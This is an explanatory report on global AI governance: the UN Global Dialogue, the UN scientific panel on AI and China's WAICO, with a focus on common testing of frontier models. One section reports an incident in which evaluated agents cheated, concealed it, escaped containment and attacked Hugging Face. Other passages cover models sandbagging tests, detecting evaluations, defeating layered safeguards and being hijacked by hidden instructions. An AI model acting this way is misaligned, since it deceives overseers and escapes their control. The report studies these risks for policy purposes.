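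| 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Compatibility of governance approaches, as a topic for discussion |

### The texts behind the Dialogue

The American resolution was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. Its passage on testing before deployment comes closer to a common testing regime than anything in the other three texts. The passage is still weak, because each government was to act in line with its own priorities and rules, and the Assembly did not specify any tests or who would run them.

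China's resolution came just over three months later and was about capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries get the equipment, skills and institutions they need. The United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The text covered training, joint research and the transfer of technology on agreed terms. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that China could cite against American export controls on chips. Neither resolution obliged the two governments to do anything, which made it easy for them to support each other's texts.

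World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, at a summit in New York that September, as an annex to the longer Pact for the Future. Russia proposed amending the Pact to address non-interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted not to consider the amendment and then adopted both documents by consensus. In the Compact, governments asked standards organizations to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability and human rights, and promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

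A UN advisory body had asked for more than this a few days earlier. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue and an "AI standards exchange", which would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems and identify where new ones were needed.

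In resolution 79/325, adopted on August 26, 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel and an annual dialogue, but no standards exchange. The resolution lists the topics for the Dialogue, which the United Nations groups into four themes on its website. The topics include the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI and "the interoperability and compatibility of artificial intelligence governance approaches". The list does not include testing or technical standards, although governments can raise them under these topics.

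Interoperability is a looser aim than a shared standard. Two countries' rules are interoperable if a company that has met one set can show that it meets much of the other without starting again. For example, two countries that both require a written risk assessment could agree to accept the same document, even if one then allowed the product and the other banned it. This would save the company money without bringing the countries' judgments about safety closer together.

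The Assembly also limited the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, as it had the American resolution. Separate UN disarmament talks deal with weapons. The distinction is awkward for frontier models, because a company can sell a model to banks for finding flaws in their software while an army uses a copy of the same model to attack networks. Governments can discuss the commercial product in the Dialogue, but not how armed forces test the systems they use or what risks they accept. UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless called for worldwide controls on AI in his opening speech in Geneva and raised the subject of "killer robots".

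### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on July 6 and 7, 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. The co-chairs' summary records more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By that count, at least 30 of the 193 member states eligible to attend did not send a delegation. Other counts of participants range from 2,200, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,200, in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

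The four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The three-hour session on safety ran at the same time as the one on human rights, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so a delegation with only one AI specialist had to choose between them.

The UN had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, which carries the UN's press release. The submissions came from people and organizations that chose to write, so they are not a survey of public opinion. But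 the governments' ranking still matters, because governments decide what the Assembly does.

The two priorities conflict less than the ranking suggests. A country without trained testers, computing power or access to models can't run a safety test, or judge whether to trust one that somebody else has run. In a panel discussion reported by eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, described the lack of oversight capacity as one of the least-discussed AI divides. Money for "capacity-building" could go to training evaluators, which would serve both aims, or to data centres or school chatbots, which would do much less for safety.

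The American, European and Chinese contributions had little in common. Tanner and colleagues record that Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, emphasized the adoption of AI, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. His request was more relevant to safety standards than Strickland's remarks, because an agreed baseline of evidence would help institutes decide what to test for.

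Two joint statements show China's priorities, one from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and one from a group of states that support capacity-building, which China leads with Zambia. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. This difference is weak evidence of a split between democracies and autocracies, because Japan's statement did not mention human rights either. Since group statements have to suit dozens of governments, they also reveal little about what China would accept on testing.

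### Proposals on testing, and what the co-chairs recorded

Some participants had hoped for a concrete result on testing. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap, with a common framework for testing frontier models as an annex. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and helped to lead the safety session, made a more modest proposal in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She suggested linking the Network of testing institutes to the UN's scientific panel, so that more countries would have a say in what the institutes measure and how. This could give China, which is outside the Network, an indirect voice in the Network's methods without a seat at the joint exercises.

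Costa Rica made the most detailed proposal in the safety session. It called for "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Governments would start with five things:

- shared terminology
- comparable classifications of risk
- consistent documentation
- compatible reporting of incidents
- methods for evaluating models in several languages

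They would meanwhile prepare for mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification, under which one country would accept the results of another's testers.

Mutual recognition is much harder than the five starting points. Chatham House recommended those five as technical measures that countries could pursue even during geopolitical tension, and it is probably right. Two governments can use the same form for reporting an incident without trusting each other. But if Kenya certified a medical chatbot and Costa Rica let the company sell it based on that certificate, Costa Rica would be relying on the Kenyan testers' skill, their honesty and their view of what counts as a harmful answer. The Network's exercises have shown that even institutes on good terms can grade the same answer differently.

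Such an arrangement could still be useful without the United States or China. Chatham House argued that if smaller groups of states shared evaluation methods, developers, particularly in poorer countries, could show that they comply with several sets of rules without paying for certification each time. This would help companies sell ordinary products more than it would help control frontier models, because few of the states likely to join have frontier developers.

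Speakers on the second day also called for independent tests of AI systems that children use, and for standards comparable to those for medicines, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). A medicine has to pass trials before anyone may sell it, so this amounts to asking for a binding rule. A government could support such a rule for chatbots and still oppose one for frontier models. The tests would also have little in common, since one might check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm and the other whether a model can attack a corporate network.

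The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on September 8, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
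2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and more coherence among existing initiatives.

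None of the four areas mentions testing or technical standards. Three correspond closely to themes on the Geneva programme. The remaining theme, safe and trustworthy AI, has no area of its own, though the fourth area includes the interoperability of approaches, which was the theme's subtitle. The co-chairs were looking for points on which most governments agreed, so a proposal like Costa Rica's could have been well received and still not qualified. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also noted differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

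### How to judge the first session

Supporters of the Dialogue value it mainly for who took part. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* described it as a response to the growing imbalance of power over AI, and the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as a move away from the usual Western-led groups. Some participants at the Brookings discussion in July thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the global South their first real chance to shape international AI governance. The UN's advisory body had counted 118 countries outside every major initiative, and the Dialogue was plainly a change for them.

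However, a seat does not give those countries much influence over the companies that build frontier models. They are mostly customers, so their best chance of affecting safety standards may be for enough of them to ask suppliers for the same documents and test results. American and Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, whatever their governments thought. The Dialogue is a convenient place to organize this, but nothing in the four areas of agreement suggests that governments have begun.

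Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, was unimpressed by the Geneva meeting. In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) argued that governments agree that AI needs governance but not on what it is for. The United States and China attended, he wrote, but were reluctant to take on collective commitments. He contrasted AI with the internet, whose designers shared the principle that networks must be able to connect wherever they are and whoever owns them, even though democracies and autocracies have fought bitterly over privacy, censorship and surveillance online.

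The comparison is helpful, though the two cases differ in incentives as much as in vision. A network that did not use the internet's protocols could not connect, so its owner lost out at once. An AI model that has not been safety-tested works just as well for the customer, at least until something goes wrong. Agreement on a purpose would not remove the temptation to skip tests, so companies would need some other reason to join a common testing regime, such as a law or a demand from buyers.

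The EJIL: Talk! article was more hopeful about the Dialogue in general but largely agreed with the critics on security. According to the article, delegations often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace. It considered universal access to the technology, along with the ability to govern it, the subject most likely to produce commitments. If so, the Dialogue could achieve its own goals while contributing almost nothing to the testing of frontier models.

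So far, the evidence on testing favors the critics. Six months of consultation and two days of meetings produced several sensible proposals but no agreed method and no plan to write one. However, the Assembly had asked the first session only for a discussion and a summary by the co-chairs, not for an agreement.

### What New York could decide

The second session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs must consult governments in order to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation explains. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The president of the General Assembly named the co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on October 16, according to the United Nations' *Global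 Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The co-chairs can record disagreement in a summary because they write it. But governments have to agree on the wording of a common understanding, and a government with strong objections can hold out for weaker language. The center sees this as the main difficulty of a universal forum, because the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder.

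Governments could use the text to say, for example, that before release, developers should test frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that testers should publish their methods. That would be a political declaration rather than a test method, and companies would not have to follow it. Governments could also invite the standards bodies or the Network to work out the method, although the Dialogue cannot order either to do so. This would be more useful than trying to draft the method in New York.

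South Korea is a suitable co-chair for such a discussion. It hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers planned to propose thresholds for severe risk, and its institute belongs to the Network. Cha has to act for all member states rather than for his own, but he can easily find people who have tested models. The Dialogue's secretariat has less of this experience. It consists of Guterres's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office (United Nations, 2026), and none of these is a testing institute.

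The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has no authority to meet after its New York meeting unless the Assembly renews its mandate. More than 500 submissions to the consultation asked for the process to continue. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, and Chatham House sees a risk that the UN will give the Dialogue lower priority under his successor.

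Cooperation between the United States and China may matter more than the UN's own procedures. Participants at the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance that autumn unless the two countries first worked together on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. They also agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which they negotiated directly, outside the UN.

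## The UN scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution that established the Dialogue. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI so that governments can debate policy using the same evidence. They synthesize existing research and do not test models. They publish an annual report, with shorter thematic briefs in between, and make no policy recommendations.

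### The members and the February 2026 vote

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. António Guterres then proposed a list of 40, and the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives.

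The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Haitao Song and Jian Wang are the Chinese members, and Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer are the American ones. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Nationality is only a rough guide to a member's ties. According to Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

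The resolution creating the Panel passed without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Newsday reported that China and Russia voted in favor, along with American allies in Europe.

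The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel can't regulate anything, so this is a little odd as an objection to it, but a government that wants no global rules may reasonably worry that agreed evidence will lead to them.

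Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### The preliminary report

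The Panel first met on March 3, 2026 and published its preliminary report on July 1, in time for the Dialogue in Geneva. The report groups its findings into seven domains (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Evaluation methods are not keeping pace with AI agents |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task brings measurable gains, if local conditions support it |
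| Economic implications | Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by an order of magnitude |
| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions hijacked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI-written false claims can persuade people as well as true ones |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Developers optimize models for a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages |
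| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

The Panel doubts that anyone can trust current evaluations. Some of its reasons, such as benchmarks that have become too easy and models that detect when they are being tested, also appear in the International AI Safety Report. The Panel puts more emphasis on who does the testing. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which go through rigorous independent assessment.

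It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, on its own initiative or because people told it to. The second possibility is especially awkward between rivals. If a Chinese laboratory certified that a Chinese model was poor at hacking, American officials would have to ask whether the developer had trained it to appear so, and Chinese officials would have the same question about an American certificate.

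One partial remedy is to train a classifier, a small program that sorts things into categories, on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but outsiders can try it on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to the internals. American testers could therefore inspect most leading Chinese models more thoroughly than Chinese testers could inspect American ones.

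The other remedies are monitoring after release and more realistic tests, in which an agent carries out long tasks in a working computer environment. Realistic tests cost more to build than quizzes, and the Panel found that few organizations had invested enough in them. Monitoring works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't see who is using them or how. The Panel also concluded that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. This is good advice, but it means two governments must agree on more before they can compare their results.

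### What the Panel could not establish

Policymakers face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act.

Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but the Panel could not say how large the risk is or under what conditions it might lead to a deliberate pandemic. The Panel also considers the military side of chemical and biological risks outside its mandate, because the Assembly limited its work to non-military matters.

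The Panel also found little evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice, although it had inventoried them at company, national and international level. It therefore can't tell governments how much harm a testing requirement would prevent.

The Panel deliberately made no recommendations, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bengio said that recommendations would politicize the Panel and interfere with its role as a source of evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). However, the members did not entirely separate evidence from recommendations. They wrote that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce risk by avoiding a race to the bottom, and that a UN platform was a promising option for continuous dialogue. Neither statement is formally a recommendation,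 but an American official who already suspected the UN of overreach might read them as recommendations.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The agents set out to cheat on the evaluation and conceal it, a goal nobody had given them. They escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined, dpa-AFX reported. The 1,200 figure counts the agents that communicated with each other, not those that attacked.

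The Panel's first thematic brief, published on September 21, was about this incident. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the members defined loss of control as the point at which people can no longer rely on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

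The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

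The Panel's brief, which Common Dreams quotes at length in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes AI systems that fail because they lack knowledge from those that pursue the wrong goal. A system that lacks knowledge usually gets safer as it improves, but one that pursues the wrong goal may get more dangerous, because better planning helps it reach that goal. A common testing regime would therefore need to measure what agents try to do as well as what they can do.

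The Panel found that safeguards in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed at once. It concluded that developers need to combine several layers of protection. If each of four layers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them could make the failures coincide, and the combined protection might then be little better than a single layer. This is why the Panel doubted whether safeguards designed today would keep working against more capable agents.

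Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the Panel, said that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. She thought these practices were a starting point but might not be enough for more autonomous agents. Developers would also need "system-level assurance", meaning evidence that both the AI and the system around it are safe. An outside inspector who tested only the model would have missed the weaknesses in OpenAI's network.

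The agents escaped during a test, which complicates the case for more testing. A government institute running a similar evaluation could have a similar accident, and a joint exercise would involve laboratories in several countries. Governments may find it easier to agree on rules for containing dangerous tests than on a pass mark, because none of them gains from an escape.

*Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed the main warnings the same day, largely in the Panel's own words. It identified OpenAI and Hugging Face as American companies but added no criticism of the United States. It left out Lu's remarks on independent scrutiny, but the report is short, so the omission is weak evidence of Beijing's views on outside inspection.

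### How the Panel differs from the UN climate panel

People often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The comparison below draws on Oweke, the preliminary report, and *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

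| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Can governments edit it? | They can change the summary; experts remain responsible for the scientific conclusions | The members claim full discretion over the content |
| How often it reports | Assessment cycles of six to seven years | Every year, with thematic briefs in between |
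| Who sets the procedures | All member governments | The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| Members' interests | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | No individual declarations in the preliminary report |

An annual report suits AI better than the IPCC's longer assessment cycle. At the doubling rate the Panel reported, the software tasks that agents can complete become roughly three to eight times as long each year, so a report on the IPCC's cycle would describe systems no longer in use.

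Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken the text, but it also makes the findings harder for them to disown. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has approved any of the Panel's report, so either can ignore it without contradicting itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested letting an advisory council review the report, as a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy.

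### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the report had not shown the Panel to be independent of companies or governments. The Panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It did not give amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. The critics said this was not evidence of capture, but that outsiders had no means of checking for it. Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she does not oppose the idea.

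Critics accused the Panel of warning about tests that developers run on their own models and then relying on such results. This objection is partly right. They cited the estimate of how fast agents' tasks are growing, but that comes from METR, a non-profit. A better example is the account of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, for which the Panel relied heavily on Anthropic's own publications. The Panel may have had little alternative, but it could have told readers how far it discounted a developer's claims.

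They also complained that the Panel had smoothed over disagreement. The Panel did report conflicting research, noting for example that relative employment had fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. But it did not say where its own members disagreed, or how strongly. A government deciding whether to rely on a finding about deceptive models would want to know how many members doubted it.

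The critics' most useful suggestion for testing was that the Panel build on rules already in force, including the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. A study of what China's pass mark for chatbots has achieved would help fill the evidence gap the Panel identified.

Oweke had anticipated some of these problems in June, before the report appeared. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, described a disagreement over how close governments should be to the Panel. The developing countries wanted more influence over nominations and a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the experts to write their own rules.

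In his view, the Panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and pursuing one can damage the other. The science suffers if governments are too involved, but they may ignore it if they are not involved at all. The American vote in February suggests that limiting governments' involvement does not satisfy a government that objects to any UN role.

According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust the Panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. A month later, Tucker and colleagues reported that the secretariat was in that office. They called for a firewall between the secretariat and the Panel's scientific work, and for pooled funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular report.

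The Panel's members wrote in a disclaimer that they had full discretion over the content and that nobody had to endorse every point. This answers the criticism about government editing, but not the criticism about company ties or the handling of disagreements. In September Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the brief, dpa-AFX reported. Their involvement could improve the Panel's technical work, but it would also make declarations of interest more important.

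The Panel released its September brief as an advance unedited version while world leaders were in New York. Oweke had noted that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel's strongest warning about loss of control therefore appeared in its least reviewed format. A government that disliked the warning could easily use this as an excuse to wait for the full report, even though less review doesn't make the warning wrong.

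### Would agreed evidence lead to agreed tests?

The Panel has made some of the discussion between China and the United States easier. Chinese and American experts have signed a report that describes the same weaknesses in testing, and the September brief defines loss of control in terms both governments could use. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also covers the behaviors that worry the Panel, such as deceiving evaluators and getting around safeguards. Scientists in the two countries seem to disagree less about what to test for than their governments' relations would suggest.

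The Panel and the International AI Safety Report do not independently confirm each other. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel, which repeatedly cites the earlier report, including on deception and the evidence dilemma. A skeptic in either capital could fairly treat them as overlapping summaries of the same research.

Agreement about the evidence could make governments less willing to accept each other's results. If experts from both countries say that models can recognize tests and hide their abilities, a cautious official has a better reason to reject a foreign certificate. The finding supports deeper access and repeated tests, which rival governments will find harder to agree to than a shared list of benchmarks. It also doesn't settle what result a model needs to pass.

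The IPCC's methods for calculating a country's greenhouse gas emissions are a more encouraging precedent than its famous assessments. Parties to the Paris Agreement have to use these methods when they report, so they measure emissions in broadly the same way even though they still disagree about how much each should cut. A common testing regime for AI would need something similar. Governments had to ask specifically for a shared reporting method, because better science alone would not have produced one.

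Governments could ask the Panel to compare the American, Chinese and European ways of testing for one dangerous ability and to identify which differences affect the result. The Panel has no such task at present, but it has said that it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, and it plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. It would still need the Network or a standards body to write and try out the testing method. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue's meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

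## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the groupings without China

China takes part in the UN's Dialogue and voted for the UN's scientific panel, but it has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, lead groupings that leave China out. None of these has produced a shared test for frontier models. They differ in what they offer members and in how much they ask of members on safety.

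### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference issued a Chinese plan for global AI governance the same day. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good". Much of the plan is about infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries. It also calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, stricter management of riskier systems, and the sharing of information about threats. It relies on the ITU, ISO and IEC for technical standards. It doesn't specify any dangerous ability to test for, nor does it ask governments to accept each other's test results.

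President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on November 1, 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China was stepping up preparations by June 2026. No other government had formally announced that it would join before July 16, when 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

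Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows. By November 9 China counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

| Region | Among the first 29 signatories | Signed July 30–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
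| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. None of the eight later signatories in the table belongs to either group. China is therefore the only member with leading frontier developers. A test that all 38 governments adopted would cover Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models but none of the strongest American ones.

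### Is the agreement in force?

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to the text of its decision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of the 38 founders to do so. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. Acceptance has the same effect in international law as ratification.

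Some reports then gave November 26 as the date the agreement took effect. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gave that date for both the agreement and decree No. 1532, by which Russia accepted it. November 26 is most likely when the decree took effect. Vesti.ru, a Russian state broadcaster's news site, had reported the decree on November 18, and many Russian government decrees take effect seven days after publication. The decree also required the Russian foreign ministry to notify China, which, as the agreement's depositary, records which states have accepted it. A Russian decree is unlikely to have set the date the agreement took effect for other countries.

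The agreement may still have been in force by the end of November. China and Russia would be enough if it needed only two acceptances, though with 38 founders a higher number is more likely. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that on November 9 the Chinese foreign ministry was still speaking of preparations and promised to get the organization working in practice. The safest conclusion is that Russia had accepted the agreement by November 26, and that nothing so far shows WAICO legally existed.

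The founders met in Beijing in November anyway. Governments often hold preparatory meetings before a treaty takes effect, so the meeting doesn't settle the legal question either.

### What the agreement contains

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It also commits the organization to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase China uses widely in its diplomacy. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together communications authorities from former Soviet countries, describes the organization in more practical terms in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists three aims: to increase cooperation on AI, widen access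 to AI technology and services, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The organization's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems interoperable and support open-source software.

"Harmonizing technical standards" is the part most relevant to testing, but it could mean several things. Members could agree on a file format that lets hospitals in Laos and Tanzania use the same diagnostic software. They could adopt existing ISO standards. Or they could fix the token limit and number of attempts for a test of hacking ability, which would be a step towards a common testing regime. The RCC's summary doesn't indicate which is meant. Neither the summary nor the Chinese ministry's account mentions frontier models, a pass mark or an inspector.

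The two summaries also leave out WAICO's organs, voting rules, budget and conditions for entry into force. In July, Ludovika, a Hungarian university's blog, complained that little was known about the organization's structure because the founding document was not public. Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has since published the agreement, but the Klerk.ru article covers the aims and the depositary, not how members make decisions.

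China's influence in WAICO will depend heavily on the voting rules. If each member has one vote, China has one of 38 and needs allies. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts, members' votes depend largely on how much capital they hold. China has a little over a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. A similar rule in WAICO would let China block a standard that every other member wanted. Funding could have much the same effect without a formal veto, because a secretariat that depends on its host for most of its money will be reluctant to publish a test that embarrasses the host's companies.

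Academic proposals for such a body went further. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, proposed building on China's 2025 initiative to create a treaty organization with authority to harmonize safety standards and to monitor. The public summaries of the actual agreement mention harmonization but not monitoring. Without monitoring, a government could endorse a WAICO standard and never carry out the testing it calls for.

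### WAICO and the United Nations

António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a say.

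Guterres's presence helped China present WAICO as a complement to the UN rather than a rival. But WAICO is not a UN agency and doesn't answer to the General Assembly. An organization can follow the purposes of the UN Charter without giving the UN a say in its leadership or standards. Guterres's remarks also support the UN's own Dialogue, where every member state already has a seat. Xinhua, as a state agency, had an incentive to choose his warmest remarks.

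Klerk.ru describes the UN as the "central platform" on which WAICO will rely. WAICO could train officials who then take part in the Dialogue, which would help the UN's work on capacity-building. It could also present agreed Chinese and Russian positions there, which would make it a caucus. Members with no testers of their own would have the least basis for questioning those positions.

### What members hope to gain

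Most members are probably joining for technology rather than safety standards. When Li made his proposal, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* listed training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among the benefits on offer. In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South.

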